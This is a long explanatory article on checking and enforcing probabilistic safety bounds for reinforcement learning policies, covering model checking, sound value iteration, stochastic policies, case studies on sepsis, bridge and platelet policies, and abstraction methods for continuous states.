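# Verifying and Enforcing Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning Policies

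## What does a probabilistic guarantee about a learned policy say?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, to maximize the total reward. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network.

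People who deploy a learned policy in a robot or a vehicle need to know how likely it is to crash, which they cannot determine from its total reward. A probabilistic guarantee is a justified statement that the policy's failure probability is below a given limit, such as 5%. The strength of the guarantee depends on which event the limit applies to, over what length of time, for which policy, and on what evidence.

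The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function Tr, a reward function, and labels such as "goal" or "collision" on the states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability Tr(s, a)(s′). This probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future, such as the charge left in a battery.

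The sum that training maximises is the return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, which works as long as the total stays finite, for example because every run ends.

A deterministic policy picks exactly one action in each state. A stochastic policy π gives each action a probability π(a|s) and draws one. Either way, fixing the policy removes every choice from the MDP and leaves a purely random process, the induced Markov chain, which moves from s to s′ with probability

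P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Tr(s, a)(s′).

For a stochastic policy, this sum combines the randomness of the environment's dynamics with that of the policy's own draws, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out. According to *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on policies for maintaining a network of bridges, the chain fixes the states visited, the transitions taken and the probabilities of all outcomes, so it covers everything an observer could see the policy do. It does not include the reward function, which Gross notes is needed for training but not for verification.

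### A robot with two routes

The running example is a robot that has to reach a goal and picks one of two routes at the start. On either route, each attempt ends at the goal, in a fall, or where it began, in which case the robot tries again. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and choosing the long route gives a one-time penalty of 2. Neither is discounted. A fall counts as failure, and the probability of failure must be at most 5%.

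| Route | Goal, per attempt | Fall, per attempt | Stays put | Expected return | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 10% |
| Long | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 7.9 | 1% |

The last two columns follow from the induced chains and, because of retries, depend only on the ratio of goals to falls. An agent that maximises expected return takes the short route, and so fails twice as often as the requirement allows. This happens even when learning works correctly, because expected return is an average. The extra falls on the short route lower that average by 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, which is less than the 2 deducted for taking the long route. A stochastic policy that picks either route with equal probability has a return of 8.45 and a failure probability of 5.5%, which is still slightly too high.

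One remedy is to penalize falling with a negative reward, but Gross objects that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability. In a model this small, someone who knows the transition probabilities can choose a penalty that makes the long route the better choice. But they have then used the model to find that penalty, and the reward an agent then collects does not show whether the penalty was large enough.

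In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a collision penalty did not stop an agent from learning a risky route. The agent flew a delivery drone across a grid of buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind would push the drone off course. It gained reward for deliveries and lost reward for collisions. It learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building. One grid world does not show how common this problem is, but the mechanism is the one in the table above.

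The gap also appears when safety is not at stake. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, takes a policy that is best at winning an orchard game and computes the probability that it picks all the cherries before a raven arrives. That probability is 0.77, while a policy chosen to maximize it reaches 0.91. Knowing that a policy is optimal for one objective is therefore not enough to determine its probability of meeting another, which has to be computed separately.

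### Failure within a time limit, and failure ever

Over bounded time, the failure probability of a policy π is the probability that a run enters an unsafe state within H steps:

Pr(sₜ is unsafe for some t ≤ H).

A guarantee over unbounded time drops the condition t ≤ H. The robot's probability of falling on the short route is 9% on the first attempt, 9.9% within two attempts, and 10% over unbounded time. The time limit hardly matters here because almost every run ends within a few attempts.

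A requirement such as "at most 5%" is incomplete until it specifies a period, such as per delivery, per day or per lifetime. If a system keeps running, an event with a fixed small probability at every step eventually happens with probability 1. A risk of 0.1% per step comes to about 10% over a hundred steps, 63% over a thousand and 99% over five thousand. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often work with a finite horizon, and they suggest using the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

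Many training methods limit a related quantity instead, the expected total of a separate cost signal. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, the expected total is the average number of unsafe steps per run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set this beside the failure probability and give the inequality that connects them:

Pr(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

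Every run that fails adds at least 1 to the count, so the average count is at least the share of runs that fail. A limit of 0.05 on the expected count therefore keeps the failure probability at or below 5%, but it can be far too strict. A robot that strays into a forbidden zone in 1% of its runs, and then spends twenty steps there, has an expected count of 0.2 and a failure probability of 0.01. The two numbers are equal when a run can fail only once, as with the falls in the example, but they generally differ otherwise. For that reason, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) treats the probability as a separate constraint.

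Discounting changes the meaning again. The discounted cost of a one-time failure equals an average of the failure probabilities over all horizons, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves:

E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] = (1 − γ) Σₕ γʰ · Pr(failure by step h).

The weight γʰ shrinks as h grows, so earlier failures count more. With γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to fail at step 50 has a discounted cost of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so it meets a limit of 0.05.

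### Reading requirements aloud

Verification tools take requirements in a logical notation that removes this kind of ambiguity. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a probability limit in front of a description of runs. The robot's requirement is

P≤0.05 [ F fall ]

where F stands for "eventually". Aloud: "the probability that the robot ever falls is at most 5%." Writing F≤20 in place of F changes "ever falls" to "falls within twenty steps". A question mark in place of the limit, P=? [ F fall ], turns the assertion into a query that returns a number, a form that PRISM's *Property specification*, from the manual of another model checker, sets apart from yes-or-no properties.

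The same formula is stricter on an MDP than on an induced chain. On an MDP, the limit must hold for every possible policy, according to PRISM's *The P operator*. The robot's requirement is therefore false on the MDP, because a policy can take the short route, but true on the chain induced by a policy that takes the long route.

Similar requirements can also allow different behavior. Gross gives two requirements for a robot that must avoid collisions, P≤0.01 [ F collision ] and P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U goal ], where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The first limits the probability of ever colliding to 1%. The second requires at least a 99% probability that the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. A robot that never leaves its charging station meets only the first requirement.

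Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run and contains no probabilities. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use an office robot as their illustration. Part of its specification amounts to

G (busy ⇒ ¬conference) ∧ F breakroom

where G means "always", ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Aloud: "whenever the conference room is busy, the robot is not in it, and at some point the robot visits the break room." A run either satisfies this or does not. To make it a requirement on a policy operating under chance, an engineer places the formula inside a probability operator, P≥0.95 [ … ], and reads it as "with probability at least 95%, the run goes like this".

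### Four things that go by the name of guarantee

Papers on safe RL attach the word "guarantee" to several different claims, all of which can carry the same 5%.

The simplest guarantee is a bound on the failure probability of one trained policy. Someone builds the finished network's induced chain and computes the failure probability. If the network picks the long route, the result is 1% and the requirement holds. The bound applies only to that network with those weights. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model wrote and edited the weights of small policy networks. One edit raised agreement with known optimal actions to 98.4% but broke a safety requirement, which only a new check could reveal.

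Theorems about rewards often apply only to the optimal policy. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that there is always a finite penalty for failure that makes optimal behaviour respect the safety constraints, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a penalty large enough that an optimal policy always takes safe actions. Training may not reach the optimal policy for the reward with the penalty added, and with neural networks there is usually no proof that it has. If the penalty makes the long route optimal but the half-trained robot still prefers the short one, the robot falls in 10% of its runs even though the theorem holds.

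A bound can also cover training, which matters because an agent that learns on real hardware can do damage long before its policy is good. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that many algorithms for constrained problems "ensure safety only at convergence". With high probability, the paper's method keeps the expected cost under its limit in every training episode. It needs a starting model with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe in every environment within that bound.

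Such results contain two probabilities, one inside the other. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2qHδ, successive policies over H updates all satisfy their q constraints. The designer chooses δ, and a smaller value requires more test episodes per update. With one constraint, a thousand updates and δ = 0.00001, the probability that no policy breaks its limit is at least 98%. Each policy may still fail as often as the limit permits. If the limit is 5% per episode, a thousand training episodes can produce fifty failures on average without breaching the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues extend the approach to failure probabilities and to the biased estimates that common training algorithms produce, but the policies may then exceed the limit by a margin. They used it to train controllers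 for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that the version on the hardware does not meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

The remaining kind of guarantee holds at runtime. A shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those it classifies as too risky. The guarantee applies to the combined behaviour of policy and shield, whether the policy is well trained, badly trained or still learning. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to the shield's model of the world. If the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

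### The strength and the reach of a check

Two bounds with the same value can rest on very different evidence. A sound bound is derived from the given model by proof or exhaustive computation. Storm, for instance, analyzes the whole induced chain and computes the failure probability up to a small numerical error. A statistical guarantee comes from sampled runs and holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%, because samples can mislead. For example, twenty test runs on the short route will all finish without a fall about 12% of the time. A sound bound has no sampling error, but any mistake in the model carries over to it. Falsification, a search for a run that violates the requirement, is weaker than either. It is good at finding bugs, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, a search that finds no violation gives no guarantee.

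*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one decision or many steps, and how strong their guarantees are. The strongest grade is "sound and complete". A sound method never certifies a policy that violates the property, and a complete one certifies every policy that satisfies it. The survey calls a method probabilistic if it estimates a likelihood or accepts some chance of error, but in "probabilistic guarantee" the word describes the requirement. Storm's computation of the robot's 1%, for example, applies a formal method to a probabilistic requirement.

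The distinction between verifying one decision and verifying many steps has the largest practical consequences. A step-wise check examines only the network and needs no model of the environment. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and its distance readings may be off by a bounded amount. The verifier has to show that no reading within that range makes the network choose "forward". The mature tools do this kind of check. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table reason over several steps, and that task has no standard benchmarks yet.

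A failure probability, however, is a property of whole runs. For the robot at the fork, a step-wise check could verify that the network picks the long route even when the sensor readings are slightly wrong, but it could not produce the 1% figure, which depends on what happens after the choice. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors lead it into states that nobody checked.

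## How is a trained policy checked against a finite model?

Computing a policy's failure probability requires a model of the environment. If that model has finitely many states, a program can list them, combine them with the policy's choices and calculate the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This method, called probabilistic model checking, gives a sound bound on the failure probability.

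### From a model to a chain

An engineer first writes down the MDP. The model checker PRISM has its own language for this, which Storm also reads. A model consists of variables and commands. Each command has a condition that determines when it applies, followed by the possible next values of the variables and their probabilities. The robot with two routes needs only one variable:

```
mdp
module robot
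  // 0 fork, 1 short route, 2 long route, 3 goal, 4 fall
  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [short] s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [long]  s=0 -> (s'=2);
  [try]   s=1 -> 0.81:(s'=3) + 0.09:(s'=4) + 0.10:(s'=1);
  [try]   s=2 -> 0.891:(s'=3) + 0.009:(s'=4) + 0.10:(s'=2);
  [end]   s>=3 -> true;
endmodule
label "fall" = (s=4);
```

The last line labels the unsafe state so that the query P=? [ F "fall" ] can refer to it by name. The model allows two commands at the fork, and the policy chooses between them.

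COOL-MC, an open-source tool that connects trained networks to Storm, fills in these choices one state at a time. It passes the initial state to the network, reads the chosen action, and adds every state to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left. If the network picks the short route, the finished chain contains the fork, the short route, the goal and the fall, but not the long route. The tool also stops exploring from any state where the answer is already known, such as after a fall.

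The tool needs only the network's output, so the procedure works equally well whatever the network's depth or internal structure. But the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must choose each action from the current state alone.

### Solving for the failure probability

Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. On an induced chain, these values satisfy

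x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe,
x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state,
x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) otherwise, summed over all next states s′.

On the short route, an attempt ends in a fall with probability 0.09 and at the goal, where the robot is safe for good, with probability 0.81. With probability 0.10, the robot is back where it began and faces the same risk as before. The equation is therefore

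x = 0.09 · 1 + 0.81 · 0 + 0.10 · x,

or x = 0.09 + 0.10x, which gives x = 0.10. For the long route, x = 0.009 + 0.10x gives x = 0.01. The failure probability at the fork equals that of whichever route the policy picks.

Without the rule for states with value 0, the equations can have more than one solution. The goal state leads only back to itself, so its general equation would be x(goal) = x(goal), which any number satisfies. Setting x(goal) to 1 would then give the short route a failure probability of 100%. Model checkers avoid this by first searching the transitions for states that cannot reach an unsafe one and fixing their values at 0, which leaves the equations with exactly one solution.

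A chain with a million undecided states gives a million equations. Programs can solve such systems directly, but according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), model checkers most often use value iteration because it scales better. Value iteration sets every undecided state to 0, then repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand side of the equations. On the short route, this produces 0, 0.09, 0.099, 0.0999 and so on. After k rounds, the value is the probability of failing within k steps, so a requirement with a limit of k steps needs only k rounds. Without a time limit, the values keep rising toward the answer, so the program needs a rule for when to stop.

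### When to stop

Values that are still far from the answer can change very slowly, so stopping once a round changes every value by less than some small threshold, such as 0.000001, doesn't guarantee an accurate result.

Suppose an engineer models the short route with a much finer time step. In each step, the robot stays put with probability 0.999999, reaches the goal with probability 0.0000009 and falls with probability 0.0000001. The robot still falls once for every nine successes, so the failure probability is still 10%. The first round of value iteration raises the value from 0 to 0.0000001. This change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports a risk of one in ten million, and the robot wrongly passes a 5% requirement.

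*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) showed that widely used tools made this kind of error. In a small example where the correct probability is 0.75, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of one millionth. A threshold a hundred times smaller gave 0.7497. Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so when the query is about failure, stopping early always understates the risk.

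Interval iteration corrects this by running a second sequence that starts at 1 and comes down. On the short route, the two sequences are:

| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.0999 | 0.1009 |

Interval iteration computes a lower and an upper bound on the correct value, so the gap between them limits the error. With the fine time step, the gap after one round is still 0.999999, so the program continues. It needs about 13 million rounds to get within one millionth of the answer. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration gave the correct result after roughly 300,000 rounds.

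Quatmann and Katoen also proposed a faster method, which tracks how many runs remain undecided. With the fine time step, each round settles one millionth of the undecided runs, and a tenth of the settled runs end in a fall. Every later round repeats this pattern, so a single round is enough to show that the failure probability is 10%. In larger models, the share of settled runs that fail differs between states, and the smallest and largest shares give lower and upper bounds on the failure probability. The average speed-up on their benchmarks was only 20%.

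*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the naive rule reached the accuracy users asked for on most case studies up to then, though nothing guaranteed this. Its method takes the naive result, guesses an upper bound slightly above it and tests whether the guess is valid. Sound stopping rules are now common. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) places the change about a decade earlier, and in the comparison in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Storm's default value iteration guarantees the accuracy of its results.

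Software that implements a sound algorithm can still give wrong results because of programming bugs, rounding errors or mistakes in external solvers, as Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. They extended Storm to also output a certificate, a set of values that a much simpler program can check. To confirm an upper bound, the checker substitutes the claimed values into the equations once and tests that none of them increases. A claimed bound of 0.11 for the short route gives 0.09 + 0.10 · 0.11 = 0.101, which is lower, so the bound is valid. A claimed bound of 0.05 gives 0.095, which is higher, so the checker rejects it. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

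### The best and worst policies

A model checker can also analyze the MDP itself, before anyone trains a policy. To find the highest failure probability that any policy can have, it takes the worst action in each state:

x(s) = maxₐ Σ Tr(s, a)(s′) · x(s′).

Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest. For the robot, these are 10% and 1%.

If the maximum failure probability over all policies is within the limit, every policy meets the requirement, even an untrained one. If the minimum is above the limit, no policy can meet it. The robot's limit of 5% lies between the minimum of 1% and the maximum, so the trained policy itself needs checking. A policy with a failure probability of 4% would meet the requirement but fail four times as often as the best possible policy.

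Maximizing over policies requires more preparation than solving a chain. If the robot could also wait at the fork, the equation there would be x = max(x, 0.10, 0.01). Every number from 0.10 to 1 satisfies this equation, so the upper sequence of interval iteration would stay at 1. Tools therefore merge each such loop into a single state before iterating. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) includes this step in its description of the algorithm.

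The same calculation also produces a policy that achieves the best value. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives two reasons to train a network instead. First, the computed policy is a table of state numbers and actions, so it does not cover a patient whose condition is not in the table. A network that takes clinical measurements as input may generalize to such patients. Second, computing the best policy becomes infeasible for large models, while checking one trained policy may still be possible.

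### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce stochastic policies. The original version of COOL-MC simplified these by following only the most probable action in each state, which can hide a risk. Suppose the robot's policy takes the long route with probability 0.55 and the short route with probability 0.45. Checking only the most probable action gives a failure probability of 1%, but the policy's actual failure probability is 0.55 · 1% + 0.45 · 10% = 5.05%, which is just over the limit.

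Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include the policy's random choices in the check. In each reachable state, they keep every action the policy might take and weight its outcomes by the action's probability, as in the formula for the induced chain. If a policy moves up in cell A with probability 0.3, and that action leads to cell B with probability 0.2, it adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of going from A to B.

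Checking only a policy's most probable actions can give a very different result from including its random choices. Gross and Spieker trained a policy for a simplified version of *Crazy Climber*, an Atari game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of ever being hit was 0 when the policy always took its most probable action and 1 when its random choices were included. The query had no time limit, so a small recurring chance of a bad move would be enough to explain the 1. In another game, with a limit of 100 steps, both methods gave a collision probability of 0.84.

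The fuller check is slower because random choices lead to more states. In that second game, the chain grew from 625 states to 15,625, and the time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. Some developers turn off the random choices when they deploy a policy, and then the faster check is the right one because the deployed policy always takes the most probable action.

### Three case studies

In 2026, Gross used COOL-MC to check policies for treating sepsis, maintaining bridges and ordering blood platelets. All three policies were neural networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. The finite models of these problems were small enough for Storm to analyze in full, so the results can be compared with the best any policy could achieve.

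| Case | Full MDP | Induced chain | Property | Trained policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 717 states, 112,821 transitions | 717 states, 35,045 transitions | Patient survives | 87.51% | 87.51% |
| Bridges | 156,579 states, 50.9 million transitions | 27,856 states, 227,468 transitions | A bridge fails within 20 years | 3.55% | 0% |
| Platelets | 1,684,220 states, 20.4 million transitions | 5,209 states, 41,987 transitions | Stock runs out within 200 steps | 2.9% | 0.00000003% |

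The sepsis model is a public benchmark that researchers built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. It sorts patients into 716 clinical conditions and offers 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The trained policy matches the best possible survival probability, as expected, since the network first learned to imitate the best policy that Storm had computed, and a shield then replaced every suboptimal action during further training. The reward was 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the average return would also have been close to 87.5%.

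The return does not indicate how the policy reached that figure, so Gross disconnected the network's inputs one at a time, rebuilt the chain and recomputed the survival probability. It dropped most when the removed input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy seems to base each dose mainly on the last one and much less on the patient's current condition. That works in this model, where past doses and present condition are correlated, but it could fail where they are not. The check of the full MDP also showed that at least 44% of patients pass through a state of severe organ dysfunction, whatever the treatment policy. The benchmark's creators warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

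In the platelet study, the policy decides how many units a blood bank should order each day. Platelets expire after five days, and demand is uncertain. The penalty was 5 for each missing unit and 1 for each expired one, and the best average return during training was −47.13. That return does not measure how often the blood bank would run out. The *COOL-MC* study puts the probability of running out at 2.9% within 200 steps, or 100 days, since each day takes two steps in the model. This would meet a 5% requirement, but under the best policy the blood bank almost never runs out.

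A further query gave a probability of 1.5% that the stock goes straight from at least five units to none, so about half of all stockouts happen without a low-stock day that could warn the staff. Sudden and gradual shortages affect the average return equally if the same number of units is missing, although a blood bank can prepare only for the gradual ones.

The bridge policy divides a shared budget among three bridges, each with a condition rating from 0 (failed) to 9. It earns a reward for every year in which all three stand, minus a deduction for maintenance costs. Because the return combines safety and spending, a cheap policy that occasionally loses a bridge can earn about as much as a more expensive one that does not. The *COOL-MC* bridge study measures safety separately. The policy's failure probability is 3.55%, which would meet a 5% limit, and the probability that some bridge reaches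 a critical condition is 11.9%. A policy exists that avoids both outcomes entirely.

The study also measured how strongly each input affects the network's decisions. The condition of bridge 1 had more influence than that of bridge 2, even when bridge 2 was in the worst state. This looks like a flaw, but its effect on safety is uncertain, because the failure probability hardly changed when Gross replaced the exact rating of bridge 1 with three coarse levels. Another test found that the policy neglects maintenance toward the end of the 20 years, a side effect of its reward. The deterioration rates in the model are partly invented, so the 3.55% does not describe any real bridges.

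### State explosion

These three models fit into the 16 gigabytes of memory that Gross used, but a few more variables would have made them too large. A state records the value of every variable, so the number of possible states is the product of the number of values that each variable can take. The platelet model has seven weekdays, five age groups of stock with 31 possible amounts each, 31 possible pending orders, and two phases per day. That makes

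7 · 31⁵ · 31 · 2 ≈ 12.4 billion

combinations. The full MDP has only 1.7 million states because most combinations can never occur, for example because the blood bank has room for only 30 units in total. A fourth bridge in the maintenance model would multiply the possible combinations by ten, and the number of joint actions by four. This growth is known as state explosion. The orchard game from *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* shows it on a small scale: a version with two trees and two pieces of fruit on each has 90 states, and the full game, with four trees and four pieces each, has about 22,500.

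For simple properties, the time model checking takes grows polynomially with the number of states and transitions. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes models with many variables difficult to check.

Checking only the states that the policy can reach shrinks some models much more than others. For the platelet policy, it removes 99.7% of the states. In a taxi game from the 2022 paper that introduced the tool, *COOL-MC*, it reduces 8,576 states to 252. For the sepsis policy, it removes about two thirds of the transitions but no states, because patients can end up in any of the 716 conditions whatever the treatment.

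The same paper includes a game in which an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full MDP has 1,077,628 states and the induced chain still has 1,000,000, one for each way to place three objects on 100 cells if they may share a cell. Every arrangement remains possible because the policy controls only the agent and the obstacles move on their own. However, the number of transitions fell from 119 million to 29 million, which allowed Storm to finish on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, where the full MDP had not fit.

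The restriction therefore rules out more states when the policy controls more of the environment. A policy that keeps stock levels within a narrow range rules out most states, but far fewer can be ruled out when traffic, patients or weather change independently of the policy.

Building the chain takes most of the remaining time, because the tool has to run the network once for every state. On the 10 × 10 grid, this took 52 minutes, and solving the equations took less than four. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had almost 3 million states and the check failed. More memory would allow a somewhat larger grid, but a third obstacle on the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of arrangements by 100.

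If a state includes a real number, such as a speed or a joint angle, there are infinitely many states, so the verifier can't list them all. It has to group them into an abstraction, a finite model whose bounds also hold for the original.

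## How can a neural policy be verified when its states cannot be listed?

There are two main ways to verify a policy whose states include real numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. One is abstraction, which groups states into regions. The other uses a certificate, a function on states that satisfies certain local conditions. Checking those conditions proves a bound on the failure probability without following any runs. Both methods give sound bounds, and both need the environment's equations and the network's weights.

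### Grouping states into boxes

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) builds such an abstraction for two standard control tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. In the other, cart-pole, it balances a pole on a moving cart, and the state has four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The physics in both tasks is deterministic, and the randomness comes from a simulated fault that makes the controller carry out each action twice with probability 0.2.

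The method starts with a box, which gives a range for every variable, such as an angle between 0.1 and 0.2 and a speed between 0 and 0.1. The network may choose different actions in different parts of the box, so the program cuts the box into pieces in which the choice is always the same. For each piece, it computes bounds on the network's output over the whole piece. If the bounds show that the network always pushes left there, or never does, the piece needs no more cutting. Otherwise, the program cuts the piece in half along its longest side and tries again.

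For each settled piece, the program then computes two new boxes, one for the normal action (probability 0.8) and one for the doubled action (probability 0.2). Each box contains every state that action can lead to from the piece. The program continues from the new boxes until it reaches the time limit, and it counts any box that overlaps the unsafe region as unsafe.

The result is a finite MDP. The policy has already fixed every action, so the only choice left is which piece of a box the system is in. The model checker picks the piece with the highest failure probability, just as it picks the worst actions in an ordinary MDP. If a box has two pieces with failure probabilities of at most 2% and 30%, the bound for the whole box is 30%. No state in the box can have a higher failure probability, but many may have a much lower one. The program can therefore split the starting boxes with the highest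 bounds and repeat the calculation, which may show that part of the original box has a bound of 2%.

Bacci and Parker could compute bounds on the probability of failure for up to seven time steps. The pendulum model had about 160,000 abstract states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and the cart-pole model had up to 75,000. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound was zero, so no run from there can fail within seven steps. Large parts of the cart-pole's starting region had bounds close to zero. But seven steps are very few for tasks in which a training episode could last 1,000 steps.

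### Interval MDPs

A stochastic policy is harder to verify because its action probabilities vary continuously from state to state. Splitting a box of states into pieces with constant probabilities would take infinitely many pieces. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) instead uses an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities.

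Suppose that, throughout some region, a driving policy brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97 and accelerates otherwise. Braking leads to a region with a failure probability of at most 1%, and accelerating to one with at most 30%. The worst case allowed by the range is

0.90 · 0.01 + 0.10 · 0.30 = 0.039,

so the failure probability in this region is at most 3.9%. With the most favorable values in the range, the result would be about 1.9%.

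Only the higher of these two numbers is a valid bound on the policy's failure probability. The lower number can be above the actual probability, because the more favorable calculation behind it still uses the worst-case position of the system within a region and counts a region as unsafe even if only a corner of it is unsafe. Bacci and Parker note that the lower number may still help guide the model's refinement.

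Mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimization method, is used to find the range of probabilities for each action. The last layer of the network gives every action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The optimizer finds the highest and lowest score each action can get anywhere in the region. An action's probability is largest when its own score is high and all the others are low, so bounds on the scores give bounds on the probabilities. If the range for some action is wider than a set threshold, the program splits the region. To choose the split, it samples 1,000 points in the region and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones.

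The shape of the regions matters too. A box can only limit each variable separately. An octagon can also limit sums and differences of two variables, so it fits slanted sets more closely. In the cruise-control benchmark, the agent drives behind another car and must not run into it. It can speed up or slow down, and starts 3 to 10 meters behind. All the results below are for this task over seven steps, and only the abstraction differs:

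| Regions | Allowed range of probabilities | Merged regions | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.50 | yes | 62% | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.50 | yes | 12% | 30 |
| Boxes | 0.33 | yes | 8.4% | 85 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 7.8% | 60 |
| Boxes | 0.33 | no | 4.0% | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 3.1% | 152 |

"Merged" means that the program saves time by treating a new region as part of an older one that contains it. The bounds in the last two rows prove that the policy meets a 5% requirement over seven steps. The bounds in the first four rows are too high to show this, although the driving is the same in every row. A high bound from an abstraction is therefore weak evidence against a policy, since it may only mean that the regions are too coarse.

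In a task where the agent must keep a ball bouncing with a paddle, the program used octagons to prove that failure within 20 steps was impossible. With merged boxes, it gave a bound of 63% on the probability of failure from the same starting region. The pendulum was the most difficult of the three tasks. The program took more than an hour to reach a bound of 5.7% over six steps, and attempts to tighten it ran out of time. The horizons of 6, 7 and 20 steps were typically the longest that the program could handle in three hours, and it spent most of that time building the model rather than solving it.

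### Splitting only where a counterexample requires it

The methods above split regions wherever the policy's behavior varies, even where the variation doesn't affect safety. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) starts from the coarsest possible model and splits a region only when an apparent failure turns out to be caused by grouping states together.

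Their regions come from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state such as x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy the same predicates belong to the same region. The first model has a single predicate, "the state is unsafe", so it has at most two regions. To check whether one region can lead to another, the program uses a constraint solver to search for a state in the first region where the policy's chosen action has an outcome in the second. This step takes a lot of computation because the solver must account for the whole network.

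The program then computes the highest failure probability in the abstract model. If this probability is within the limit, the policy is safe, because the abstraction includes everything the policy can do. If it is above the limit, the program has a counterexample, which is a set of abstract paths that lead to an unsafe region and have a total probability above the limit. A counterexample is spurious if no real starting state has a failure probability above the limit.

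In a version of the two-route example, the robot has a battery. Its network chooses the short route if the charge is at most 20% and the long route otherwise, and the robot always arrives at the fork with a charge of 40%. One region contains all states at the fork with a charge of up to 50%. Since the network chooses the short route in some of these states, the abstract model allows it throughout the region, and the upper bound on the probability of failure is 10%. The path to a fall on the short route is spurious, because the network chooses that route only at charges the robot never has at the fork. The program compares a state where the network chooses the short route, say with a charge of 10%, with the state the robot actually reaches. It adds a predicate that separates them, such as "the charge is at most 20%". The robot's region now contains only states where the network chooses the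 long route, and the bound drops to 1%.

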